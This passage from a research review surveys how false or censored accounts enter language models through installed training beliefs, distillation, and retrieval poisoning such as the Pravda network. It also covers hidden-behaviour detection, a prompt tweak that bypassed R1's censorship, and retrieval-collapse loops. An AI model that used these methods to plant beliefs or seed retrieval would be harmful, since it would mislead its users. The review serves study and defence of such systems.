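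The probe could flag an installed claim even if the model believed it. It seems to have relied partly on traces left by the synthetic documents, which use words of surprise much more often than ordinary web text does. When asked whether it held any surprising beliefs, a trained model often named the installed claim.

Sutradhar and Roger instead translated activations from the middle of the network into words and looked for terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms were prominent when the original model processed a false fact from its prompt. In the model trained to accept such facts, the terms were about as rare for false facts as for true ones. This makes it less likely that the trained model still represented the facts as false, though it could represent doubt in ways this search would miss.

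Different tests can therefore give different answers about whether a model believes something. The gravity model used its false law to solve problems but rejected the law when asked to criticise it. The reward-hacking model consistently endorsed a view, but that view did not control what it learned next. These distinctions hardly matter to someone who only asks about the Kansas vote, because the model gives the wrong result and argues for it.

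### Politically sensitive accounts in released models

Developers could use similar training to install a political account in a product, but an answer that favours a government is not enough to identify the cause. The model may have learned the account from pretraining text, including state propaganda in web data, or from post-training. Separate software may also filter the answers. Comparing a base model with its assistant version can help to separate these causes, because both have the same pretraining.

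Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) provide some evidence of this kind in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They found that the base and assistant versions of Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, diverged on prompts about subjects that are politically sensitive in China. This is consistent with post-training having caused the difference, but they do not claim that the developer installed it deliberately.

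One method fine-tunes a reference model to copy another model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts where the two still differ. For Qwen2.5, only two of the 518 groups of test prompts were relevant to the suspected censorship. The method's ranking scored 0.54 with one measure of difference and 0.30 with another, where 1 is perfect and a random order scores about 0.16. The method detected unusual processing of some sensitive prompts, but it does not identify which stage of post-training was responsible or what the model would say.

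*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the full DeepSeek-R1 model through DeepSeek's own service and found few outright refusals. More often, the answers left out sensitive material and used language typical of Chinese state media. The service may have applied its own filtering, so these results cannot be attributed to a particular training stage.

Censorship can spread through distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. *R1dacted* (2025) collected more than 10,000 prompts that R1 censored and found that the censorship carried over imperfectly to models distilled from R1. Fine-tuning on a model's answers can therefore pass on its omissions, whatever caused them. A simple change to the prompt largely bypassed the censorship in R1, which suggests that the model could still produce much of what it normally withheld.

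## When does a document override what the model learned?

A model can repeat a false account it was never trained on if retrieval places that account in its context. If the model learned a different account in training, it could repeat either one. Early results seem to conflict on which it favors. Models kept their trained answers about 47% of the time in a 2021 experiment, and followed the document about 96% of the time in a 2023 experiment. Much of the gap comes from how the researchers made the passages that contradicted the trained answers.

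### Swapped names and newly written passages

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name. One edited passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917. When asked who the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

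Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, instead had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting a different answer. One passage named Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and described a royal palace there. They used only questions on which a model gave a stable answer, and had it choose between its original answer, the passage's answer and "uncertain". When ChatGPT was given two such passages and did not choose "uncertain", it chose the passages' answer 96% of the time. The rates for seven other models ranged from 84% to 98%.

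Xie and colleagues also gave the same models passages with swapped names, and the models were then far more likely to keep their trained answers. Swapping a name leaves the surrounding details in place, so a passage that calls London the capital of the USA and later mentions the Washington Monument still points to Washington, D.C.

The two studies differ in more than coherence. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a set of questions and then tested them partly on the same ones. Among answers that matched either the original or the swapped name, they calculated the share that matched the original. In one comparison, this share was 29.5% for questions from the training set but 1.5% for questions whose answers had not appeared in training. For questions from the training set, it rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. The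 47% figure, a later summary from Jeripity Venkata (2026) in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, does not show this variation.

Fine-tuning also affected how much the models relied on a passage. Each training question came with a passage found by a search program, and models trained on less relevant passages later ignored passages more often. When Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped names to the training data, the 29.5% fell to 2.6%. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) likewise found that models with good retrieval relied mostly on the passages. Whether a model follows a document therefore depends partly on how developers train it.

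### Three situations in one test

Jeripity Venkata argues that researchers had been comparing three different situations. In the first, the model receives a document, and nothing brings out its own answer. In the second, the context contains both the model's own answer and a document that contradicts it. In the third, instructions tell the model which of the two to use. In May 2026 he reported testing five models in all three.

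The test used 450 questions from PopQA, a public set of questions about people, films, books and similar subjects. It paired each question with one sentence written to assert a wrong answer. For a little-known film directed by Gus Trikonis, the sentence named David Nutter as the director.

To create a prior commitment, he placed the model's own earlier answer in the conversation as its reply. In the next message, he said that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and repeated the question. For the last situation, he used 100 of the questions and told the models to rely on their own knowledge, because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model followed the false sentence.

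| Model | Sentence alone | After committing: all facts | After committing: obscure facts | After committing: well-known facts | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
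| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

The instruction had the largest effect. Models told to use only the document followed the false sentence essentially every time, and when they were told to use their own knowledge, the rate fell to between 6% and 71%. By default, Gemini almost always gave up its earlier answer, but it could keep that answer when told to.

DeepSeek gave the document's answer in 53.4% of its replies and kept its own in only about 21%. The other 25.5% matched neither answer, often because DeepSeek hedged, so the 53.4% figure alone makes it seem to have kept its own answer more often than it did.

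### Popularity and commitment

Jeripity Venkata used monthly Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a fact had appeared in a model's training data. The obscure facts were about subjects with 27 to 373 views a month, and the well-known facts were about subjects with at least 2,893. After a commitment, the odds that a model followed the false sentence fell by 31% to 40%, depending on the model, for each 2.7-fold increase in views.

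Claude resisted the false sentence more when its subject was more popular, and this effect adds up over a wide range of views. The fitted coefficient for Claude is −0.391 per unit of the natural logarithm of views. Suppose Claude follows the false sentence 95% of the time for a subject with 100 views a month, which is odds of 19 to 1. A subject with 100,000 views is 6.9 logarithmic units higher, which multiplies the odds by $e^{-0.391\times 6.9}$, or about 0.067. The new odds are about 1.3 to 1, so Claude would still follow the false sentence about 56% of the time.

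When the sentence appeared alone, a fact's popularity made little difference except for Llama, which followed the sentence for 94.7% of obscure facts and 72.0% of well-known ones. Some of the sentences Llama did not follow were absurd, such as one naming John Farrow, a film-maker who died decades before the series was made, as the director of *Breaking Bad*.

The effect of prior commitment is harder to interpret. In another version, a single message contained the words "You said", the model's earlier answer, and then the false sentence. GPT-5.5 still followed the sentence 98.2% of the time and Claude 94.2%. Jeripity Venkata concludes that a model treats its own earlier reply differently from a user's report of it. But only the longer conversation included a warning that a new source disagreed, which could have caused part of the drop.

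The models also originally answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so the false sentence often replaced an answer that was already wrong. Popularity may partly reflect whether the model was originally right, which the main analysis did not control for. In the single-message version, Llama followed the false sentence on 83.0% of the questions it had originally got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. The other four models showed no significant difference.

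Jeripity Venkata worked alone, and his discussion contains at least one error, giving GPT-5.5's rate for obscure facts, 94.6%, as its rate for well-known ones. Most of the questions concern creative works. A program scored the answers by matching strings of at least six characters, so it could miss a short surname. The test differs most from ordinary use in that it used a bare sentence in place of a web page.

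### Longer passages and instructions to check them

An instruction to ignore a document may work less well against a full passage than against a single sentence. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave GPT-5.2 passages but told it to answer from its own knowledge. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with what it had learned, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly and 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly. GPT-5.5, under a similar instruction, followed Jeripity Venkata's false sentences only 6% of the time.

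The two results are compatible because the tests differ. Sun and colleagues used questions with more than one acceptable answer, so their plausible passages came from real sources and supported a real position. Their models also chose from four options. A plausible passage on a disputed question is probably harder to disregard than a single false sentence about a film, but nobody has varied these features one at a time.

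*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gave six models full false passages about news events. The basic prompt warned that the passage might be wrong and told the model to give the answer it believed. For events before the models' training data ended, five of the models gave the passage's false answer between 34% and 82% of the time. For later events, all six did so between 72% and 94% of the time. Without a passage, the models could answer at most 10% of the questions about later events, so they usually had no correct answer of their own for the passage to override.

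Asking a model to check the passage could make false answers more common. Lai and Huang wrote a prompt that told models to verify that the passage was sufficient, consistent and trustworthy, and to treat it as the main basis for the answer. On the earlier events, o4-mini's rate of false answers rose from 33.9% to 87.0%, and GPT-5.1's from 42.7% to 74.8%. A fluent false passage can easily pass a check for relevance and consistency. The same prompt also reduced GPT-5.1's accuracy on true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because the model declined to answer.

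A test on 902 questions about recent events examined which part of the prompt did the harm. Telling five models to prefer the passage, with no mention of checking, raised the rate of false answers in all of them compared with the basic prompt. The prompt that included the check produced fewer false answers than the one that didn't, but for o4-mini it still produced more than the basic prompt. The instruction to prefer the passage therefore seems to be the harmful part, although the prompts also differed in other wording.

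Another prompt warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told the model to prioritize its own knowledge. On the earlier events, this prompt restored between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers that the checking prompt had displaced. Accuracy on true passages changed by less than a percentage point. But the prompt only helps if the model has learned the fact. On the 902 recent questions, o4-mini still gave the false answer 75.2% of the time. A Gemini model wrote all the passages and judged the answers, and no person reviewed its judgments, so the exact rates should be read with some caution.

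Technical methods that strengthen reliance on context have a similar drawback. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) took questions that a model answered correctly without help and added wrong information from a database of facts. An ordinary model gave a wrong answer for 20% of these contexts. The figure was 70% with AdaCAD, a method that gives more weight to the context as the model generates each token.

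### Disputed and changing facts

Popularity is a poorer guide when a fact changes or people disagree about it. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes experiments with facts that never change, facts that change over time and facts that depend on a point of view. Documents shifted the models' answers most for the unchanging facts, and a fact's changeability was a better predictor of the shift than its popularity. This is awkward for retrieval, because a model most needs a current document for facts that change.

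The measure may partly explain this surprising result, because it captures how far a document shifts the whole distribution of a model's answers. If the model already spreads its probability over several accounts of a disputed event, a document supporting one of them shifts that distribution less. A small shift would then not always mean that the model rejected the document.

Jeripity Venkata looked for the same effect by counting edits to each subject's Wikidata entry, and found none after controlling for popularity. This only weakly contradicts the earlier finding, because his questions were mostly about stable facts, such as who directed a film, and he counted edits to the whole entry rather than changes to the fact in question.

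A model may also recall only one of the accounts that sources give of a disputed fact. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models about 1,094 little-known facts on which sources disagree, without showing them any documents. For instance, one source gives Mother Teresa's birthday as August 26, 1910, and another gives August 27. The best model, Kimi K3, named both accounts on 52.4% of the questions and only one on another 45.3%. Models tended to recall the account that more web documents supported. So a document that contradicts a model may give the less common account, and the model is not necessarily wrong to follow it.

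Artificial conflicts can also exaggerate how much models resist documents. Augenstein reports that models resisted documents less often when the evidence came from real web pages. They relied more on text that resembled the question and on fact-checking articles, which tend to be direct and assertive. References to outside sources had little connection with whether a model used a document.

### When the documents disagree

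A search usually returns several pages, which may disagree. *Don't Pick a Winner* cites a finding that 57% of web queries bring up contradictory paragraphs. Xie and colleagues varied the number of passages on each side of a conflict. The table gives the share of answers that matched the model's trained answer, excluding "uncertain" responses.

| Passages supporting the trained answer | Passages against it | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
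|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 63.3% | 75.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% |

When GPT-4 was given one passage supporting its trained answer and two contradicting it, it kept that answer half the time. With one passage on each side, it kept its answer to the most popular questions about 80% of the time. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Keeping an answer that some of the evidence supports can be reasonable, but GPT-4 had answered only about half of the original questions correctly, so many of the answers it kept were probably wrong.

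The order of the passages mattered for some models. Llama 2 7B kept its trained answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came last, but order hardly affected GPT-4. When Xie and colleagues cut the contrary passage down to a bare answer, ChatGPT chose it 18.8% of the time, down from 56.7%. Cutting the supporting passage in the same way made almost no difference. Jeripity Venkata's single sentences might have had much less effect next to a full page supporting the truth.

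An irrelevant passage can make a model abandon an answer it learned in training, even if the passage contains no alternative. When given one unrelated passage with questions it had already answered, ChatGPT repeated its earlier answer only 9.8% of the time and chose "uncertain" 72% of the time.

Newer models still have trouble reporting both sides when sources conflict. Sun and colleagues gave models two conflicting passages and scored the models on whether they presented both answers. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when both passages were plausible. In related tests with a single contrary source, repeating the passage increased the models' reliance on it about as much as adding an explanation did. In the remaining errors, the models favoured whichever answer appeared more often.

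*ConflictScore* (2026) gave models conflicting pages from Google searches on 100 questions and asked them to write a three-paragraph report on each question's subject. GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B often took one side, and explicitly telling them to balance the evidence helped only modestly. These are small models, so larger ones may do better. But if models fall back on the account they learned in training whenever the pages conflict, users given different pages could read the same one-sided story.

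### Copying and recall inside the network

A language model processes text in layers, each with two main parts. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, which lets the model copy an answer from a document. Feed-forward networks then transform the information at each token and appear to supply many stored facts, such as a country's capital.

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) looked for individual attention heads that push a model towards either the capital city it memorised or the one in its context. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) identified both kinds in GPT-2 XL, an early model. When the context included passages for and against the answer learned in training, GPT-2 XL gave that answer 97.6% of the time, copying it from the supporting passage instead of retrieving it from its weights. This may be why one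 supporting passage made models so much more likely to give the trained answer in the tests by Xie and colleagues.

Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, found that a document can also weaken the recall of stored facts. They worked with models that process both text and images, and measured the model's preference as

$$M=\ln P(\text{trained answer})-\ln P(\text{document's answer})$$

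A positive $M$ means the trained answer is more likely. Paraselli and colleagues stopped the tokens that name the subject, such as a building, from attending to the document, and $M$ shifted sharply towards the trained answer. They then kept this block but restored the feed-forward outputs from the normal run, and most of the shift disappeared. So in the normal run, attention to the document had suppressed the output of the feed-forward networks that would have supplied the stored fact.

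Pictures are another test of this explanation. A model needs more layers to recognise a building in a photograph than to read its name, so when the building is pictured, the document's influence should arrive too late to suppress recall. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma 3 12B kept its trained answer 2% of the time if the text named the building and 83% of the time if a picture showed it. The larger Gemma 3 27B had almost no gap.

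Whether a document overrides training also depends on the kind of fact. When the subject was named in text, Ministral 3 14B kept its trained answer for 91% of questions about a building's country but only 7% of questions about a celebrity's birth year. Paraselli and colleagues tested only facts that each model could recall, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the difference.

Attention heads that copy text and feed-forward layers that store facts have overlapping roles. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes an attention head that can itself map a country to its capital. Augenstein reports that removing most feed-forward neurons hardly changed a model's predictions, and suggests that attention weights may hold much of the knowledge. Stronger stored associations could explain why documents override popular facts less often, but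 these experiments did not test that. They also used open models much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

### How long the document's account lasts

A document changes only the context, so it doesn't affect later conversations that don't include it. Jeripity Venkata's test relied on this: he started a new session for each question so that a false sentence about one film could not affect the answers about another.

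Within a conversation, an account can outlast the document it came from. If the software drops an old page to make room but keeps the model's replies, a reply that repeated the page stays in the context, and the model can draw on it just as it draws on an earlier commitment.

The account can reach a later conversation only if something puts it back into the context. A memory feature can save notes and insert them the next time the same user starts a conversation. Retrieval can bring the account back for everyone, by finding the same page whenever someone asks. An error that spreads this way is easier to correct than one learned in training. If a page gives the wrong year for the collapse of the river town's bridge and the site corrects it, the next person to ask can get the right year without any retraining.

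## What decides which account retrieval supplies?

A corrected page about the bridge helps only if it is among the few texts the search software gives the model. The software chooses texts mainly by how closely they match the question, so it may supply false ones or ten copies of the same article.

### How the software picks a few passages

Before anyone asks a question, the software splits each page into passages, such as single paragraphs, and stores an embedding of each one. When a question arrives, a program called a retriever converts it into an embedding too and scores every stored passage against it. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, write the score as a dot product:

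$$s(q,d)=\langle h_q(q),\,h_d(d)\rangle$$

Here $h_q(q)$ and $h_d(d)$ are the embeddings of the question $q$ and the passage $d$. The dot product multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. The software sorts the passages by score and copies the top few into the model's context. Some systems use an older method, BM25, which scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight.

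Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. Three independent pages report that a flood destroyed the river town's bridge. A fourth page blames saboteurs, and four other sites copy that page with a few words changed. The software keeps the three best passages.

| Passage | Embedding | "Did saboteurs destroy the bridge?" (0.6, 0.8) | "What did engineers find after the collapse?" (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
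| Engineers' report | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Newspaper story | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Museum page | (0.7, 0.2) | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Sabotage rumour | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.60 |

If the rumour appeared on only one page, the question about saboteurs would bring up the rumour, the newspaper story and the engineers' report. But the four copies have almost the same embedding as the original, so they also score close to 1.00, and versions of the rumour fill all three places. The model then reads three sites that agree, with no sign that they share one origin. With the same pages on the web, the question about engineers brings up the three flood pages and none of the copies.

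Splitting pages can also do harm. If a fact-check quotes a rumour in one paragraph and refutes it in the next, the model might receive only the first paragraph.

### The Pravda network

A network of pro-Kremlin websites called Pravda mass-produces near-copies. The sites have operated since April 2022 and mostly republish material from Russian state media, officials and influencers. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), a report by a company that rates news sites, describes about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries. It cites an estimate that they publish around 20,000 articles every two days. Few people read them. For example, one English-language site had about 955 visitors a month.

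NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It worded each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. Six chatbots answered "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" by repeating as fact that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network, which was never available in Ukraine. Of all 450 answers, 33.6% repeated the false claim, 48.2% refuted it and the rest gave no clear answer.

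A few weeks later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported a much lower figure. The researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five asked about details that appeared only in Pravda's stories.

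| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Wording | Neutral, leading and malicious | Yes-or-no questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counts as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact or with a caveat | Confirming it |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33.6% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to Pravda | 12% | 8% |

Wording explains much of the gap. NewsGuard did not publish separate results for each style of prompt, but it gave some to the German broadcaster DW. In *Fact check*, Walter and Muros (2025) report false answers to neutral or leading prompts in "around 16% of all cases". If that means 16% of the 300 answers to those prompts, the malicious requests drew false answers about 69% of the time. If it means 16% of all 450 answers, the neutral and leading prompts drew false answers 24% of the time and the malicious ones 53%. Either way, the malicious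 requests produced more than half of the false answers. Alyukov and colleagues made no such requests, so their 5% is better compared with 16% or 24%.

How caveats are scored probably matters less. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* reports that, of 570 answers in NewsGuard's 2024 audit of another Russian network, 152 repeated a claim outright and 29 repeated it with a caveat. If the proportions were similar in 2025, leaving out the answers with caveats would reduce the 33.6% only to about 28%.

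Several other differences could account for the rest. NewsGuard tested more chatbots and did not publish their individual results. Its leading prompts assumed the claim was true, whereas "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" invites the chatbot to check. By April 22, when Alyukov and colleagues ran their test, searches could return coverage of NewsGuard's report, which named several of the claims as false.

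### Flooding or a shortage of better pages?

NewsGuard attributes the false answers to "LLM grooming", the deliberate flooding of the web with claims so that AI systems will repeat them. Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, topics on which good sources are too scarce to compete. Their best evidence comes from asking chatbots whether US laboratories were developing biological weapons in Ukraine, and then asking the same about Armenia. Many news outlets have debunked the Ukraine claim, and no chatbot linked to Pravda when asked about it, but Copilot linked to Pravda in all eight of its answers about Armenia.

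All 34 links to Pravda appeared in answers to five of the 13 questions, and none appeared in answers to the three questions about widely debunked claims. This is partly because the researchers had chosen the most specific questions to match details found only in Pravda's stories. They also didn't count the reliable pages available on each question. A shortage of reliable pages can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT and Gemini never linked to Pravda, while Copilot supplied 28 of the 34 links. Whether a chatbot links to Pravda also depends on its search system and filters.

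Linking to Pravda and repeating its claims were largely separate problems. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the 21 false answers and linked to the network in none of them, although it may have read pages it did not cite. Only four of the 34 answers with Pravda links used them to support a false claim. But of the other 30, ten presented the reports as conflicting, and only one identified Pravda as a source of disinformation.

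The evidence for grooming is mainly evidence of intent. The Pravda sites have few human readers, and at a conference in Moscow in January 2025 the propagandist John Mark Dougan said that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". Neither fact shows that the flooding works. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would produce Pravda links in answers to all kinds of questions. They add that a network targeting data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda translates whatever its sources publish.

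The last argument is weak, because a network that republishes everything will fill many data voids without aiming at them. In the bridge example, retrieval of the rumour depended both on its copies and on few other pages closely matching the question, so flooding and data voids are compatible explanations. Alyukov and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out targeting, but their results suggest that flooding has little effect where good coverage exists.

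Blocking the network's sites would not remove its claims from search results, because the original sources would remain. A model can also retrieve the claims from more trusted pages. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, found Wikipedia articles that cited Pravda sites.

An audit that counts only Pravda links can miss most of the Russian state material in chatbots' answers. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek with 300 queries about the war in Ukraine, in five languages. Only two links led to the Pravda network, but 18% of the answers cited a source attributed to the Russian state, such as the broadcaster RT. In one case, ChatGPT cited an RT article that an Azerbaijani site had reposted.

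Chatbots also cited such sources more often when the question's wording was more loaded, doing so for 11% of neutral questions, 18% of biased ones and 24% of malicious ones. Similarity ranking would produce this pattern, because a request for examples of Ukraine "forcibly grabbing men off the street" closely resembles articles making that accusation. But a chatbot may also choose more partisan search terms when a user asks for partisan evidence, and the test can't separate the two effects. The test also counted only citations, so it doesn't show how often chatbots accepted the sources' claims.

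### Pravda pages in training data

These audits tested chatbots that could search the web, but a false answer could still have come from the model's weights. Sometimes the dates rule this out. One chatbot in NewsGuard's audit cited a Pravda article from February 20, 2025, about two weeks before the audit report appeared. The article was too recent for the model to have learned it in training.

Propaganda could still affect later models through their training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining. By November 2025 the archive held roughly 40,000 pages from the English-language Pravda site, up from 37 a year earlier. Even if all 40,000 were in one monthly release, which contains about 2 billion pages, they would make up only about one page in 50,000.

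DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from those pages. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model whose training data ends in December 2023, before most of them existed. As a substitute, it gave the model the opening of older propaganda texts and checked whether the model continued them word for word:

| Material | Presence in Common Crawl | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An RT article about supposed US laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | The model reproduced it almost exactly |
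| The site "Reliable Russian News" | Nearly 10,000 pages | The model did not reproduce its text |
| Main pages of Glassbridge, a pro-China network | Many sites, but no article text in the pages checked | The model did not reproduce its text |

The nearly 10,000 pages were in the crawl but had no detectable effect, so a page's presence in a crawl is weak evidence that it influenced a model. Developers remove duplicates and low-quality pages before training, and the crawler sometimes saves a page without its text, as it did with Glassbridge. Even if a page enters training, the rest of the data may contradict it. In the experiments on synthetic documents, training a false claim into a model generally took thousands of consistent texts, mixed with only an equal number of ordinary ones. The Pravda pages are mixed with far more other text and cover many subjects.

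The RT result shows that propaganda can survive a developer's filtering. But a model that can continue an article from its first sentence won't necessarily present the article's claims as true when someone asks about them. DFRLab's prediction that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew later models therefore goes beyond its evidence.

### Do retrievers favour machine-written text?

Language models make near-copies easy to produce, and some retrievers rank machine-written text above human writing with the same meaning. Huang and colleagues tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections in which a language model had rewritten the human passages. They scored the top five results on a scale from −1 (all machine-written) to +1 (all human-written).

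Only the five retrievers trained on questions paired with passages that people had marked as relevant consistently favoured machine-written text. They scored below zero on every collection, though not always significantly. Other retrievers gave mixed results. When Huang and colleagues trained three of these on MS MARCO, a widely used set of such question-passage pairs, all three shifted towards machine-written text. Contriever's score on the MS MARCO passages, for example, fell from +0.280 to +0.012.

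Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, also found that the preference for machine-written text comes from training. On a set of scientific claims, the original Contriever ranked the relevant human passage first for 27.7% of queries and the machine rewrite first for 22.7%. After training on MS MARCO, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. But the same training weakened another retriever's preference for machine-written text on those claims. That retriever ranked the human passage first for 5.3% of queries and the machine rewrite first for 20.3% before training, and for 9.3% and 13.7% afterward.

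Huang and colleagues think the retrievers learn a shortcut. In MS MARCO, passages marked as relevant tend to be more predictable to a language model than the others, and machine-written passages are also more predictable. When both the right and wrong passages in training came from the marked set, the average preference score was −0.023, compared with −0.097 under the usual method. But predictability explains little by itself. Its correlation with the retrievers' scores was never stronger than −0.033, and Xion and Nejdl found that predictability, as measured inside the retrievers, matched relevance little better than chance.

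The effect is also modest. A score of −0.097 means that machine-written passages took about 55% of the top five places, with higher places counting for more. An even split would be 50%.

How a page is written can matter more than the retriever's bias. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) collected ten pages from Google for each of 1,000 questions. They then added up to 20 machine-written articles per question, which combined material from those pages and included their distinctive words. When half of the available pages were machine-written, those pages took 68% of the top ten places under BM25 and 76% when a language model ranked them. When two-thirds were machine-written, they took about 80% under either method. BM25 only matches words, so its results must reflect the articles' keywords and close fit to the question.

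In a second test, the added articles contained deliberate errors and did not draw on the original pages. When they made up two-thirds of the pool, they filled only 19% of the top ten places under BM25 and almost none when a language model ranked the results.

Yu and colleagues call the first result a collapse in diversity, but they measured who wrote the pages, not how many different claims the pages made. Accuracy of the final answers stayed between 68% and 71%. An article that merges several sources might give the model more claims than any one of them, but if every article merges the same ten pages, the articles add no independent accounts.

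### When a model retrieves its own answers

A loop could form if people publish a chatbot's answers as articles and the chatbot later retrieves them. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this for 1,019 questions, such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?", using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In each round, a model answered a question ten times from a set of web passages. It then expanded one or more of the answers into articles, which served as sources in later rounds.

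Answers to questions about the best product, person or place counted as collapsed when all ten named exactly the same items. Answers to broader questions counted as collapsed when every pair checked were paraphrases of each other. By these definitions, 79.6% of 1,528 simulations ended in collapse. In the most realistic version, the model's articles had to compete with the original pages in a search. In the largest test of this kind, on 742 questions, the share of questions with collapsed answers rose from 7% to 74%. There was no collapse without the model's own articles.

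The process also changed which answers remained. In a version that replaced every source in each round, *Half-Life* appeared in all ten first-round answers about the best video games but had disappeared by round ten. Nine runs of the question about streamers ended with different sets of names, so chance strongly affects the outcome, as it does when models are trained on their own outputs.

Machine writing in general did not cause the collapse. A detection program classified about 40% of the original pages as machine-written, yet only 3% of the questions about products, people and places had collapsed at the start. The models cited human-written pages 7.4% of the time, other machine-written pages 9.4% of the time and their own articles 38.9% of the time. Among articles that a model rated equally direct, relevant and well organised, the models still cited their own 2.9 times as often as the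 others.

One explanation is that a model recognises its own style, but these articles also answered the exact question in the form the model would have used. Druck and Smith did not test whether a model favours another model's articles in the same way, which would help to separate these explanations. The simulated loop was also much tighter than the real web, because no new human writing appeared and every article entered a small pool of sources for the same question. The 79.6% figure therefore shows how unstable such a loop can be but does not measure how often it occurs in practice.

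### When retrieval widens the range of accounts

The strongest evidence that retrieval adds variety comes from *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 different requests per topic, such as "write me an essay about democracy". A program split the answers into separate claims and grouped those with the same meaning. The researchers used the entropy formula to calculate an effective number of claims per topic, and adjusted for differences in how completely each sample covered the possible claims.

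The models produced an effective number of about 940 claims per topic from trained knowledge alone and about 1,600 with retrieval. The web pages from a Google search contained about 3,110. GPT-5 had the highest figure of any model, at 2,621. The search figure covers up to 40 pages per topic, whereas the retrieval system drew on 20 and gave the model at most 1,000 tokens from them, so part of the gap reflects how much text was available. Newer models generally produced more varied claims than older ones, but larger models produced less varied claims than smaller ones.

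The apparent conflict between this result and the collapse that Druck and Smith found may come from how each study supplied passages. Wright and colleagues worded their requests in 200 ways and shuffled the paragraphs that matched well, so different answers drew on different text. Druck and Smith asked each question in the same words, and the passages became more alike as the model's own articles accumulated. Neither study repeatedly asked a model the same question with and without retrieval, which would most directly test whether retrieval gives people who ask the same thing more varied answers.

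The variety of the sources also matters. Wright and colleagues sorted their topics into 13 groups, 12 for individual countries and one for general topics, and found that retrieval helped more in groups where the search pages were more varied (a correlation of 0.73). Topics about the United States gained more than those about many other countries, probably because the researchers searched from there.

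More sources do not always make answers more varied, because a model can reduce the differences between them. Druck and Smith counted how many of ten sources mentioned each item and how many of ten answers did. Items generally appeared in more answers than sources, and once about five sources mentioned an item, further mentions had little effect on how many answers included it. People who ask the same question may therefore all see items that only half of the sources mention.

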